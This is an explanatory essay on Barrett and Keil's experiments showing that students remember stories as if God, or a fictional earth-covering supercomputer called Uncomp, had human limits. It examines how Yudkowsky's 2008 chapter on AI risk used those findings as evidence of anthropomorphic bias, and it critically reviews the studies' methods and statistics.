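# Experiments on human-like ideas of God, and their use as evidence of bias in imagining AI

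## What did the 2008 chapter say about God, computers and bias?

*Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996), by the Cornell psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, reported experiments in which university students' professed beliefs about God often differed from the idea of God they relied on while following a story. Students who described a God without human limits later misremembered stories as if God had them. The work belongs to the psychology of religion, but one version of the experiment replaced God with a fictional supercomputer, which brought the study to the attention of people who write about artificial intelligence. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, cited the study as evidence that people imagine AI in human terms even when they believe it is nothing like a human.

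### The chapter and its author

Yudkowsky's chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic. Its other chapters cover asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and similar threats. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that supported research on the very long-term challenges of AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He also founded LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, and has since become one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Opinions of him vary, and a hostile reviewer in the New Statesman (2025) denied that he is a serious person.

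The editors, Bostrom and Cirkovic, wrote that AI was neither an ongoing nor an imminent catastrophic risk, and that it was a more controversial cause for concern than disease, though in the long run it might be the main challenge humanity faces. Yudkowsky wanted to persuade readers that a machine far more intelligent than people could arrive very suddenly, and that its makers would need to know beforehand how to give it goals in line with human values. He called a machine with such goals "Friendly AI". In *Two draft papers*, which announced a draft of the chapter to several mailing lists in June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) described it as the new standard introduction to that subject. He was therefore writing for newcomers, and after a short introduction he began with anthropomorphism.

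The reason for that order is in the first sentence of the 2008 chapter, where Yudkowsky writes that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. People can use statistics to estimate the risk from asteroids, and physicists can rule out some disasters by calculation, but neither method was available for AI. Since many biases grow stronger when information is sparse, Yudkowsky expected them to be especially harmful in thinking about AI. He asked readers to first read his other chapter in the same book, a survey of research on errors of judgement.

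### Anthropomorphism as a process and as an error

Anthropomorphism means attributing human features to something that is not human, whether or not the attribution is mistaken. A sailor who literally believes the sea is angry is wrong, but a woman who thinks her dog misses her may well be right.

Much of the confusion around the word "anthropomorphism" comes from using it both for a way of thinking and for the mistakes that this way of thinking produces. The philosopher Mike Dacey separates the two in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*. He notes that some writers define anthropomorphism as the error of crediting animals with human-like traits they lack. Dacey instead treats it as a process in which people understand nonhuman minds by analogy with their own. This process can give right or wrong answers, and research has to find out when it gives each.

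Dacey's main example is a 1961 photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee, on his way to the capsule that would carry him into space. Ham appears to be grinning with excitement or pride, but in chimpanzees that expression signals fear. The viewer forms a false belief by applying a rule that works well on human faces to a chimpanzee's face. The mistake does not overestimate Ham's intelligence, since happiness takes no more intelligence than fear does. Dacey adds that Ham still looks happy to people who know that he was probably frightened.

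The narrower definition is the usual one on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's own forum. The forum's entry on anthropomorphism, created by a user named PeerInfinity, defines it as an error and attributes it to the habit of asking "what would I do in such a situation?" and taking the answer as a prediction. According to the entry, this habit often works well when the other party is human.

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky writes that to anthropomorphize is to "expect humanlike properties of that which is not human". This definition sounds neutral, but it appears under the heading "Anthropomorphic bias", and by the end of the section he has rejected the process as well as the errors it produces. On this view, a person who predicts what an AI will do by consulting her own feelings is reasoning badly, even if the prediction comes true.

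### Why people would model other minds on their own

The argument starts with population genetics. Suppose a complex trait needs ten genes, and each gene is present, independently of the others, in half of the population. The share of individuals with all ten is then (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Natural selection has little effect on machinery that works in only one animal in a thousand. A gene that depends on a second gene brings no significant advantage until the second is reliably present. So complex machinery with interlocking parts has to be universal within a sexually reproducing species, and the remaining variation is comparatively shallow. In Yudkowsky's example, one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

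He applies the same reasoning to minds. People in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show these emotions with the same facial expressions. Evolutionary psychologists call this the psychic unity of humankind.

Yudkowsky holds that humans evolved to predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. If human minds share their basic machinery, each person's own mind is a good model of everyone else's. He argues that this method was safe in the ancestral environment because every powerful intelligence that people met there was another human.

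The same universality makes the method hard to notice. Anthropologists don't report that a tribe breathes air and tells stories, because all humans do. People overlook what all humans have in common, so they have trouble noticing when they attribute it to something else. Yudkowsky's example is Agent Smith, the supposed artificial intelligence in the 1999 film *The Matrix*, who is cool and impassive until he confesses his disgust with humanity, when his face shows the human expression for disgust. Yudkowsky (2006) had already opened a journal article with this argument and the same film example.

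Yudkowsky also gives the example of William Paley, the eighteenth-century theologian who saw the intricate order of living things as the work of a designer. The actual cause was natural selection, a mindless process. Yudkowsky says this mistake was so hard to escape that it took someone like Darwin to do it.

### The passage on the experiments

The points about robins and facial expressions give a reason to expect people to anthropomorphize, but people might stop doing so once they firmly believe that a thing is nonhuman. Paley's example doesn't settle this, because he did not know about natural selection. Yudkowsky therefore turns to Barrett and Keil for evidence about people who hold the correct belief and make the mistake anyway.

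Yudkowsky describes the experiments in one paragraph of the 2008 chapter. He first claims that experimental subjects anthropomorphize unconsciously, and often against their deliberate beliefs. He writes that Barrett and Keil's subjects strongly professed that God has properties no human has, such as being in more than one place at a time or attending to several events at once. Barrett and Keil then gave the same subjects stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning. When the subjects answered questions about the stories or retold them, their words suggested that God was in a single place and did one thing at a time.

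Yudkowsky calls another part of the study serendipitous for his purposes. Barrett and Keil gave an additional group the same stories, with God replaced by a superintelligent computer called Uncomp. To match God's presence everywhere, they described Uncomp as having sensors and effectors (the parts with which a machine acts on the world) covering every square centimetre of the earth. Yudkowsky reports that this group also anthropomorphized strongly, though significantly less than the group that read about God.

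Yudkowsky concludes from these reports that even people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still visualize scenarios as if it were human-like, though not quite as much as they do with God. He calls this the key result. His earlier sentences describe what particular subjects read and how they responded, but here he generalizes from a made-up computer in a story to AI, and from one study's subjects to people in general.

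The God experiments suit his purpose for a reason he doesn't state. Dacey, who cites the same study, gives it in a parenthesis, describing the mistakes as errors "by the subjects' own lights". To show that someone has a false picture of a thing, a researcher normally has to know what the thing is really like. Nobody can check a student's picture of God that way, and in 2008 nobody could check a picture of a superintelligent machine either. Comparing the picture with the student's own professed belief exposes an inconsistency without anyone having to know what God or such a machine is really like.

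Yudkowsky's only experimental evidence that the bias persists even when people hold a contrary belief comes from Barrett and Keil. His other references in the section concern evolution, the emotions that all cultures share, probability theory and a film.

After this passage in the draft of 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) called anthropomorphic bias "insidious" because it happens without intent, without awareness and in the face of apparent knowledge. The printed book omits this sentence, so anyone who quotes the word is quoting the draft. The omission changes little in the argument, since the printed passage already opens with the claim that people anthropomorphize unconsciously and against their beliefs. Draft versions have stayed in circulation. Yudkowsky (2007) offers a PDF labelled "draft" on his page for the chapter, and his institute hosts a Korean translation of the August text, Yudkowsky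 (2006), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.

### The monster on the magazine cover

After describing the experiments, the chapter gives an example that readers can test on themselves. The covers of old pulp science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed that a giant insect with an entirely separate evolutionary history would desire human women.

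Yudkowsky doubts that anyone reached this conclusion by reasoning about insects. He thinks the artist probably never considered the monster's mind, and instead treated the attractiveness of a woman in a torn dress as a property of the woman, like her height, that the monster would naturally respond to. The physicist and probability theorist E. T. Jaynes called the general mistake of taking a fact about one's own state of mind for a fact about the object the "mind projection fallacy". Jaynes applied the term to states of knowledge, as when people speak of a "mysterious phenomenon" though the mystery lies only in their own ignorance.

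The cover therefore shows how people can project human traits onto another mind without feeling that they are guessing about it. The students in the God experiments projected human limits, such as being in one place at a time. The artist also projected a human motive, and motives are what Yudkowsky mostly worries about in AI.

In the draft, Yudkowsky imagines how the illustrator might respond to the objection that a male bug would more likely want female bugs. The illustrator replies that the aliens would soon discover how much nicer soft skin is than a hard exoskeleton, and would re-engineer themselves to like it. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy at one remove. Advanced aliens might be able to alter their tastes, but a creature that likes exoskeletons has no reason to want to stop liking them unless it already shares a human sense of what would be better to find attractive. The illustrator's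 reply only moves the human assumption one step back in the reasoning, and a longer chain of reasoning would make it harder to notice.

The dialogue was not published, but the 2008 chapter keeps its warning that if a conclusion began as a projection, a neutral-sounding argument found for it later adds no support.

### Evolutionary biology as practice

Yudkowsky recommends that readers who want to reduce this bias in themselves study evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics, which can show students that their intuitive answer was wrong. Natural selection builds complicated, effective things without thinking, so it is a real example of something people cannot predict by empathy. Early biologists put themselves "in evolution's shoes" and expected it to do what they would have done. The result, in his words, was "a great deal of nonsense", which biologists began to clear away systematically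 only in the late 1960s. He cites George Williams's 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, in which Williams attacked the habit of explaining traits by their benefit to the group or the species.

Yudkowsky offers no evidence that the training carries over to thinking about AI. Research on racial bias that Dacey reviews provides some indirect support. In one experiment, participants had to tell tools from weapons after glimpsing a black or a white face, and those told to avoid using race made more racially biased errors than those given no such instruction. In a later experiment with a similar task, participants who planned to think the word "safe" whenever they saw a black face showed less bias, but planning to think "accurate" had no such effect. Dacey concludes that specific contrary information helps more than a general demand to be unbiased. Worked cases from biology are more like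 specific contrary information than a general demand, but the split-second judgements in these experiments are very different from considered forecasts about machines.

### From bias to prediction

To show why the bias matters for AI, Yudkowsky ends the section by asking the reader to imagine a map of all possible minds. Humans fill a tiny circle, biological life as a whole fills a slightly larger circle around it, and the rest of the map is open to AI. He argues that this space is so large that anthropomorphism is not a legitimate way to reason about machines.

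He opens the next section of the 2008 chapter with the consequence: "We cannot query our own brains for answers about non-human optimization processes". He uses "optimization process" to mean anything that reliably steers the world towards a narrow set of outcomes, whether or not it has a mind. The trouble, he thinks, is that people always get an answer anyway. People told only that something is an "intelligence" will put themselves in its place and form expectations about it. He suspects this is one reason AI researchers so often promised more than they could deliver.

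Yudkowsky takes his alternative from civil engineering. Engineers cannot say whether an arbitrary structure will hold a 30-ton vehicle, but they can design a particular bridge that they know will, because they choose designs they understand. He argues that ignorance of how to build a friendly AI is not deadly as long as the builders know they are ignorant. The risk of catastrophe comes from builders who are confident that their machine will be friendly on the basis of only a vague mental picture. Yudkowsky does not think such builders are protected by knowing that a computer is not a person, because the people who read about Uncomp knew that too.

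## How did the God experiments work, and what did they find?

Barrett and Keil's article covers several studies with different participants and tasks. Yudkowsky left out some details that affect how much his argument can rely on these studies. Studies 1A, 1C and 3 established the basic effect with stories about God. Study 1B replaced God with the supercomputer, and Study 2 tested whether the stories themselves had produced the result.

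### Why Barrett and Keil did not simply ask

Catholic, Protestant, Jewish and Islamic teachers describe God as infinite, all-knowing, free of physical limits and different in kind from anything in nature. Yet believers often talk about God as if God were a very powerful person. They say that God sees, or that God did one thing and "then" another, as if a timeless being acted in time. Theologians usually treat such talk as metaphor. Barrett and Keil wanted to know whether it reflected how people actually think about God.

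Barrett and Keil did not expect direct questions to settle this. Students asked about God would probably answer with abstract theology, and would hesitate to admit to a more human picture because it might look childish. Barrett and Keil called this problem "theological correctness". Philosophy Talk's blog post *Theological Correctness Part I* compares it to political correctness, giving the example of a teacher who sincerely says that pupils of all races are equally likely to misbehave, but still suspects the pupils of colour first when something disappears from the supply closet.

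A person's professed concept of God is what she says about God when asked directly. Her working concept is the idea she relies on while following or retelling a story. In 1996, "theological correctness" mainly referred to a nuisance that made professed concepts a poor guide to working ones. In *Theological Correctness* (1999), Barrett used the term for the whole pattern, in which one person holds several versions of the same concept. On this account, people use a simple version when they need quick inferences and a theological one when they can reflect slowly.

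### What memory errors can reveal

To study people's working concept of God, Barrett and Keil borrowed a method from the psychologists John Bransford and Nancy McCarrell, who had shown in 1974 that people's prior beliefs can distort their memory of what they hear. Listeners fill the gaps in every story from what they already believe, and they can later misremember what they added as part of the story, as Barrett explains in *Cognitive Science of Religion* (2007).

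An older experiment gives a simple example of people remembering the scene a sentence describes but not its exact words. Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972), in *Sentence memory*, had people listen to a sentence about three turtles resting on a floating log while a fish swam beneath them. Many later thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. People who heard that the turtles were beside the log rarely made this mistake. The changed pronoun was the same for both groups, as Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) point out in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, so the wording cannot explain the difference. But the scenes were different, because a fish beneath turtles on a log is also beneath the log, while a fish beneath turtles beside it is not.

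The turtle result may be fragile. Rachev ran the only replication on record of the experiment by Bransford and colleagues, in Bulgarian in 2025, and found no significant effect of this kind, though the attempt is classified on record as uninformative. Peter Westh, a scholar of religion at the University of Copenhagen, cites other support for the general point: people who read about a wedding in a foreign culture distorted the story to fit the weddings they knew (Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*).

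Bransford's team used the known arrangement of the turtles, the log and the fish to predict errors. Barrett and Keil reversed this reasoning, using their students' errors to infer how the students thought of God. The inference depends on the assumption that the errors came from the students' idea of God. They might also have come from difficult questions, a habit of saying "yes" or the wording of the stories, and much of the later argument about the experiments concerns these possibilities.

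### The boy in the river

In one story, a boy is swimming alone in a fast, rocky river. His left leg gets stuck between two large grey rocks, branches keep bumping into him, and he begins to struggle and pray. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world when the boy starts praying, but before long God pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets his leg out. He struggles to the bank and falls over, exhausted.

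In this story-recall task, the students then heard a series of statements and said whether each had been in the story. Base items were statements about the story's plain facts, such as "The boy was swimming alone", for which the correct answer is "yes". One God item was "God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy". The correct answer is "no", because the statement adds a human limit that was not in the story.

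The students knew only that God was busy with the other prayer when the boy began to pray. God may have finished that prayer first or answered both at once. Students who picture a God who can do many things at a time have no reason to assume that he answered the prayers one after the other. Answering "yes" makes that assumption, as most people would if the rescuer were a lifeguard.

A "yes" does not contradict the student's theology, because an almighty God could choose to answer prayers one by one. Barrett and Keil still counted it as anthropomorphism. They reasoned that being able to answer prayers this way does not mean God did so in the story, so the student must have added that detail.

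This is reasonable for the boy in the river, but less convincing for some of the other statements. In another story, a woman lost in a cave prays aloud, and God responds by pushing a stone aside to reveal a tunnel. Barrett and Keil marked students wrong for agreeing that "God heard the woman's prayer and helped her", presumably because the story doesn't mention God hearing anything. But believers commonly speak of God hearing prayers, whether or not they think God hears as people do, so students who agreed may only have been accepting a fair paraphrase.

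### Seven human limits and no human motives

The God items covered seven human characteristics:

- moving from place to place
- being in a particular place
- needing the senses to gather information
- doing only one task at a time
- having a single focus of attention
- having limited senses
- being unable to separate sights, sounds or smells that compete with each other

These are all human limits on where God is and what God can do or perceive at once, not goals, values or emotions. The stories do give God feelings, such as enjoyment of the smell of a chef's cooking and pleasure when a girl returns a baby bird to its nest. But Barrett and Keil wrote those feelings into the text, so the test could not detect whether the students would have supplied human motives on their own. The experiments therefore do not directly test Yudkowsky's main worry about AI, which concerns motives.

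Westh adds that only about half of the list is specific to beings with minds. Moving, being in one place and doing one thing at a time also apply to ordinary physical objects. So some of what Barrett and Keil called anthropomorphism could be a tendency to treat God as an object in space rather than specifically as a human.

### What the students professed and what they remembered

Barrett and Keil recruited 52 student volunteers aged 17 to 28 for the three versions of Study 1, and randomly assigned 22 of them to Study 1A. The volunteers included Baha'is, Buddhists, Catholics, Protestants, Hindus and Jews, and many said they were atheist or agnostic. All of them answered with their own idea of God, on the assumption that God exists. An atheist's questionnaire therefore recorded her concept of God rather than a belief, but we can still ask whether she used the same concept in both tasks.

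The students listened to eight stories of about 100 words each on a cassette. After each one they wrote down who the main character was, whether they thought the author was male or female, and whether the author was over 30. These questions were meant to create a delay and make the students think about the story as a whole. In pilot tests without a delay, some people had remembered particular phrases better than the general content. The students then answered 44 base items and 22 God items testing their recall of the eight stories, with about two seconds for each item. Barrett and Keil kept this time short so that students would answer from their general picture of the story.

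Barrett and Keil planned to give half the students the questionnaire about God before the stories and half afterwards. After seven students in each order, they noticed that those who started with the questionnaire seemed to do better on the God items, so they gave everyone else the stories first. Four students left before completing the questionnaire, which left 18 to analyse, seven of whom had answered it first.

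On the questionnaire, 17 of the 18 students (94.4%) said that God can perform several mental activities at once, and the same number said that God can read minds and knows everything. Everyone who answered the question agreed that God does not need to be near something to see or hear it. When asked where God is, 75% chose everywhere, 18.7% chose nowhere, 6.3% chose many places at once, and nobody chose one place at a time.

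Their memories of the stories did not match this. The students answered 86.2% of the base items correctly but only 38.8% of the God items. On average, they wrongly remembered about 13 of the 22 statements about God as part of the stories. Guessing would have given about 50%, and the students scored reliably below that (the 95% confidence interval reached only 47.9%), so they were leaning towards the human version rather than just unsure.

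The God items may also have been harder, since they depend on finer distinctions than whether a boy was swimming alone. Barrett and Keil answered that, if so, students who did well on the base items should also have done well on the God items, but the correlation between the two scores was only .092. This is weak evidence, because with 18 students that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.5. The score below 50% is a better answer to the objection, since difficulty alone should lower scores only to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

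A habit of saying "yes" could push God scores below 50%, because the correct answer to every God item was "no". It would lower base scores much less, because 21 of the 44 base items called for "yes". But the base scores limit how strong the habit could be. A score of 86.2% means about six errors in 44. Even if all six were false "yes" answers, that would be about a quarter of the 23 base items whose correct answer was "no", compared with 61.2% of the God items. Students may still say "yes" mainly when an item is hard. To check for this kind of effect, Barrett and Keil ran Study 3, which had no items to agree with.

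### Adjusted accuracy

Some people simply remember stories better than others. To allow for this when comparing groups, Barrett and Keil divided each student's accuracy on the God items by the same student's accuracy on the base items:

adjusted accuracy = God-item accuracy ÷ base-item accuracy

A student who matched both averages in Study 1A would score 38.8 ÷ 86.2, or about 45%. A student who did as well on the God items as on the plain facts would score 100%, which Barrett and Keil took to be the highest score one could expect.

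Subtracting adjusted accuracy from 100 does not show how often students used a human-like concept of God. Westh does this with the group's average of 45.1% and concludes that they used one in 54.9% of instances. But someone with average base accuracy who tossed a coin for every God item would have an adjusted accuracy of 58%.

The 45.1% comes from the 15 students who heard the stories before seeing any questionnaire, whom Barrett and Keil used as the control group for the other versions of Study 1. They report the same averages, 38.8% and 86.2%, for these 15 students as for the 18 in the main analysis, although only 11 students were in both groups. If answering the questionnaire first helped, the control group should have done somewhat worse. Barrett and Keil do not explain the match, and they may have copied one pair of figures by mistake.

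### Thinking about theology first

If students have a theological concept of God available, reminding them of it should change what they remember. In Study 1C, 15 other students spent ten minutes answering five questions in their own words before hearing the stories. The questions were about whether God can be in two places at once, do more than one thing at a time, act on or perceive things without being near them, sense several things at once, and gather information without using senses.

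These students answered 47.3% of the God items correctly, compared with 38.8% in the control group. The difference in adjusted scores was statistically significant. The students did better than the control group on 15 of the 22 God items, worse on five and equally well on two. They did no better on the base items, so the questions had not just made them pay more attention.

The improvement was small, about two items out of 22, and the students still got more than half of the God items wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from students guessing what the recall items were testing, because one of the five questions resembled one of the stories. The question asked whether God could work on a crossword puzzle while listening to a thousand people's prayers, and in the story God is helping an angel with a crossword when a lost woman prays.

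Individual scores also differed widely from the average. One student, who wrote a thoughtful answer about whether an all-seeing God can choose not to see something, got 90.9% of the God items right. Another, who wrote that such issues had never been foremost in their thoughts, got 54.5%. A third, who only referred back to an earlier answer, got 27.3%. Barrett and Keil picked these three as illustrations, so they don't show that careful reflection leads to better scores. But scores varied more in this group than in Study 1A, and some students admitted to a very human-like theology. The five questions may have strengthened the human picture of God in those students, and their errors conflicted little with the beliefs they professed.

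### Retelling the stories

The recall items mentioned human limits, so the students only had to agree. In Study 3, Barrett and Keil removed this prompt. They gave 13 new participants four of the stories in print and asked them to rewrite each in their own words, with no time limit. Participants could add or omit details to clarify and preserve the meaning. Two scorers independently looked for added language that suggested either a human-like God or a God without human limits. The scorers agreed 94.9% of the time.

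Most retellings stayed close to the original, but 26 of the 52 added human limits to God, and 12 of the 13 participants did this at least once. Only one participant added anything to make clear that God lacked such limits. In one story, God is listening to two birds beside an airport when a jet lands so loudly that the birds cannot hear each other. God then listens to the jet until its engines stop. One participant added that "the noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds". Another went much further, making God a homeless man in one story and the president of a large corporation in another, but elsewhere called God "an unthinkable force".

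A habit of saying "yes" cannot explain these additions, and neither can forgetting, since the participants had the text in front of them. Westh points out that they could also reflect for as long as they liked, which is a problem for the idea that people fall back on a human-like God when they have to think fast. If following a story makes the theological concept hard to use, the difficulty must come from something other than time pressure.

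Barrett and Keil called Study 3 preliminary, and it has gaps. The scorers knew what anthropomorphism was and were looking for it. Nobody retold the stories with another character in God's place, so we can't tell how many of the additions were specific to God. One participant wrote that the river story "suggests that God cannot listen to more than one prayer at a time", which attributes the limit to the story and leaves the participant's own view unclear.

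Barrett and Keil also do not report asking these 13 people what they believed about God. The 13 were a separate group from the people who had filled in the questionnaire, though Yudkowsky treats the two groups as the same in his summary. They would probably have professed much the same beliefs about God as the students in Study 1A, but Study 3 provides no direct evidence that any of them contradicted their own beliefs.

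### Two concepts of God, or one?

Barrett and Keil concluded that people have at least two concepts of God, which they use in different settings and which may be incompatible. They also raised the possibility that some students have only the human-like concept and cover it with theological vocabulary in formal settings. If so, these students know theological phrases about God but can't use them to work out what God would do.

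Philosophy Talk rejects the related idea that believers are only pretending. The author grew up reciting the Apostles' Creed in church every Sunday and remembers people professing it sincerely. But a person can sincerely repeat a sentence that plays no part in her other thinking, so the concept could still be hollow. That would be a problem for Yudkowsky, whose argument needs people who really believe one thing and picture another. Study 1C gives him some support, because thinking about the professed concept for ten minutes changed what students remembered. This should not have happened if the concept were entirely hollow, unless the questions had tipped them off.

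His claim that people anthropomorphize unconsciously has less support. Barrett and Keil write in their abstract that students distorted the stories "without any awareness of doing so", but they describe no test of awareness and do not report asking students afterwards whether they had noticed any conflict between their answers and their beliefs. The claim is a plausible guess, because a student who says "yes" presumably thinks she is remembering the story.

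### The limits Barrett and Keil set on their results

Barrett and Keil wrote all the stories about a God who acts in the world and deals with people, and they warned that people who do not think of God in this way might respond differently. The sample was too small and religiously mixed for them to compare faiths, though they saw no obvious difference between believers and nonbelievers.

They also drew no firm conclusions about any particular human limit, because the design could not show which ones people really attribute to God. They did list traits that students seemed to give God, such as doing tasks in sequence and moving from place to place, and Yudkowsky's summary is similar. But they claimed only that the errors, taken together, fit a human-like God better than the God of the theological traditions that most of the religious students came from.

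## What happened when the stories were about a supercomputer?

In the stories, God watches, listens and enjoys a smell, and language like this might make any character seem human. As a control, in Study 1B, Barrett and Keil played the same stories to 15 other students but replaced God with Uncomp, a supercomputer they had made up. If the wording alone had caused the errors about God, students should make just as many about Uncomp. Fewer errors would mean that at least some of the errors about God came from the students' own idea of God.

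Barrett and Keil were therefore looking for a difference between the two groups. Yudkowsky wanted evidence about machines, so he was more interested in the errors that remained.

### A computer that covers the earth

Before the stories began, the students heard a description of Uncomp twice. In it, the year is 4093, and the United Nations has built Uncomp to help keep the peace and do good in the world. The machine consists entirely of pairs of microscopic disks, which cover every square centimetre of the earth and never move.

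One disk in each pair is a sensor. The sensors give Uncomp abilities roughly like sight, hearing, smell, taste and touch, all without contact. They also detect heat, chemicals and electrical activity, including that of the brain, so Uncomp can read minds. The other disk is an effector, which can move any object without touching it or being near it. Uncomp can also change how people think and feel.

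Uncomp has no central processor, so according to the description it is "not anywhere in particular". It performs many functions in many places at once. It also has a program for ethics and a program for emotions, both running across the entire network.

Barrett and Keil chose these properties to match, as far as a physical thing can, those people commonly attribute to God. Yudkowsky calls Uncomp superintelligent, but the description is mostly about how much it can perceive and do at once. Nothing in the description implies that Uncomp reasons better than a person.

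The students then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz to show that they had understood. Fourteen of the 15 made no mistakes. The other got one question wrong, about whether Uncomp can move, and immediately heard the right answer.

The stories needed only small changes. People call to Uncomp instead of praying, and Uncomp helps a United Nations delegate with a crossword puzzle, where God had helped an angel. The experimenters did not tell this group that the study was about ideas of God.

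### Fewer errors, but still many

The students answered 49.1% of the items about Uncomp correctly, while the control group answered 38.8% of the items about God correctly. Adjusted for each student's memory of the plain facts, the averages were 59.9% for Uncomp and 45.1% for God, a statistically significant difference (p < .025). The Uncomp group did better on 15 of the 20 items that Barrett and Keil compared, worse on four and equally well on one. It answered slightly fewer of the base items correctly (81.5% against 86.2%), so more careful listening does not explain its better performance.

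As Barrett and Keil had predicted, students made fewer errors in the control study, which replaced God with a computer called Uncomp. But the reduction was only about a sixth, from 61.2% of statements wrongly accepted to 50.9%.

The difference is also less secure than it looks from the p-value of .025. Barrett and Keil compared the adjusted scores with a quick test that can be done by hand. It counts the students in the higher group who scored above everyone in the lower group, and adds the students in the lower group who scored below everyone in the higher group. The total was seven out of 30 students, about the smallest number that passes the usual 5% threshold. The p-value is .025 only because Barrett and Keil had predicted which group would score higher. Without that prediction it would be about .05, and one fewer student at the extremes would have made the result non-significant.

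Another problem is that the two groups' averages may cover slightly different sets of statements. Barrett and Keil dropped two items about location for the Uncomp group because Uncomp's description had already dealt with its location. But the 38.8% they give for the control group is the same figure they report for all 22 God items, so they may not have dropped the two items there. If they didn't, the control group's accuracy on the same 20 statements could have been anywhere from about 33% to 43%, and the gap between the groups from about 6 to 16 percentage points. The item-by-item comparison avoids this problem, and it also favoured the Uncomp group.

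### The description as a reminder

The two groups differed in preparation as well as in the main character of their stories. Just before the stories, the Uncomp students heard twice that Uncomp can do many things at once and is in no particular place, and they passed a quiz on it. The control group had no such preparation.

A fairer comparison might be with the students in Study 1C, who wrote about God's properties before they heard the stories. Their score of 47.3% on the God items was less than two percentage points below the Uncomp group's. Westh uses the group averages to calculate adjusted scores of 60.2% for Uncomp and 54.9% for Study 1C, and calls the difference insignificant. He suggests that the same mechanism produced the results in both studies.

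If Westh is right, students did better with Uncomp because they had just been reminded of its properties, and they would do about as well with God after a similar reminder. Yudkowsky's summary correctly says "significantly less" for the comparison that Barrett and Keil tested, but the gap may have little to do with any difference between God and a computer.

### Three explanations for the remaining errors

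Barrett and Keil found it curious that students who had just passed a quiz on Uncomp then made so many errors about it. They offered three possible explanations.

1. Uncomp was a new idea and had no stability. As the students heard the stories and answered questions about human-like actions, they may gradually have turned it into a human-like character.
2. The description was too new and complicated for most students to apply while following a story, even though they could answer a quiz about it. They may have fallen back on a human-like picture because it was easier to use.
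3. Students may have found the description hard to accept because Uncomp is a physical machine with parts and mechanisms. They might have coped better with a being that was not part of nature at all.

Barrett and Keil thought the second explanation more likely than the first, but they had no evidence to decide between them. If the first explanation were true, errors about Uncomp should have increased from the first story to the last, and faster than errors about God. They report no such comparison. Study 2 gives some support to the third explanation, because students made few errors about super-agents from "another dimension of existence", though those students also had the stories and descriptions in front of them.

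According to Barrett and Keil, all three explanations follow from the fact that God is outside nature and Uncomp is not. This is clearly true only of the third. The first two depend on Uncomp being unfamiliar or complicated, and an unfamiliar god would cause the same difficulties.

They concluded that Uncomp "cannot be a proper substitute for God" in this kind of experiment. They wrote that the results could suggest only that human-like ideas play a larger part in stories about God than in stories about Uncomp. This conclusion is about God, with the computer as a point of comparison.

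In their general discussion, Barrett and Keil went further and wrote that students had anthropomorphized both God and a fictitious supercomputer, Uncomp, so the effect was not restricted to God. They left open whether people use a human model for anything that has intentions or only for things they understand poorly. They also considered the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie's theory that people treat anything new or ambiguous as human until they have enough evidence against it. The theory would explain the errors about Uncomp, but they noted that it still lacked empirical support.

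### Were the students guessing?

The broader conclusion assumes that participants made errors about Uncomp because they pictured it as human-like, but the errors might also have come from confusion. In Study 1A, Barrett and Keil could rule out guessing because the God scores were reliably below 50%.

Barrett and Keil did not apply the same standard to Uncomp, and the score of 49.1% would not have met it. They argued instead that this score was much lower than expected from the description and the students' good memory for the base items. The low score shows that the students often failed to use the description, but not that they used a human-like picture in its place. Barrett and Keil's preferred explanation does not establish this either, because students who find a description too complicated to apply may guess.

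The average is also imprecise because there were few students. Barrett and Keil don't report how widely the Uncomp scores varied. If they varied as much as the scores in Study 1A, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 57%, or from about 38% to 60% with the wider variation of Study 1C. Both ranges are consistent with a real lean either towards the human version or away from it.

An average near 50% does not mean every student was guessing. Some may have pictured Uncomp as very like a person while others kept the description in mind. Students may also have given Uncomp some human limits and not others. Individual scores or results for each item could help settle this, but the article gives neither for the Uncomp group.

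The base items provide some evidence that students were not just guessing or saying "yes" to everything. The average student got 81.5% of the 44 base items right, which means about eight errors. Even if all eight were false "yes" answers, students would have accepted only about 35% of the false statements about plain facts, compared with 50.9% of the false statements about Uncomp. Students may have found the statements about Uncomp easier to accept because they pictured the machine as human-like, but those statements also required finer distinctions than whether a bird was a robin.

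### The machine that moved

Most false "yes" answers about Uncomp, like those about God, did not contradict what the students knew. For example, a machine that can do many things at once could still stop helping with a crossword puzzle in order to help a lost woman.

Movement is different because the description of Uncomp rules it out. Some students still remembered the stories as describing Uncomp moving, even though all of them had either answered the quiz question about movement correctly or heard the right answer straight afterwards. These errors come closest to what Yudkowsky describes, since the students knew a fact about a machine and then followed a story as if that fact were false. In one way they are stronger evidence than the errors about God, because nobody had told the students to think of God as unable to move.

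Barrett and Keil do not report how many students made this mistake or which statements led to it. One likely candidate is the statement that the rescuer "had already left", from the story about the woman lost in a cave. She wakes to find that someone has moved a rock and nobody is there. A student with two seconds to answer might go from "she saw no one" to "it had left" without imagining a network of disks travelling out of the cave. Even a student who did imagine Uncomp moving need not have thought of it as human, since ordinary objects move too.

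### Answers that fit the description

Barrett and Keil dropped the two items about location because the description had already supplied the information, but the same reasoning applies to other items they kept. For example, one of the seven human limits they looked for was needing the senses to gather information, and Uncomp gathers all its information through sensors.

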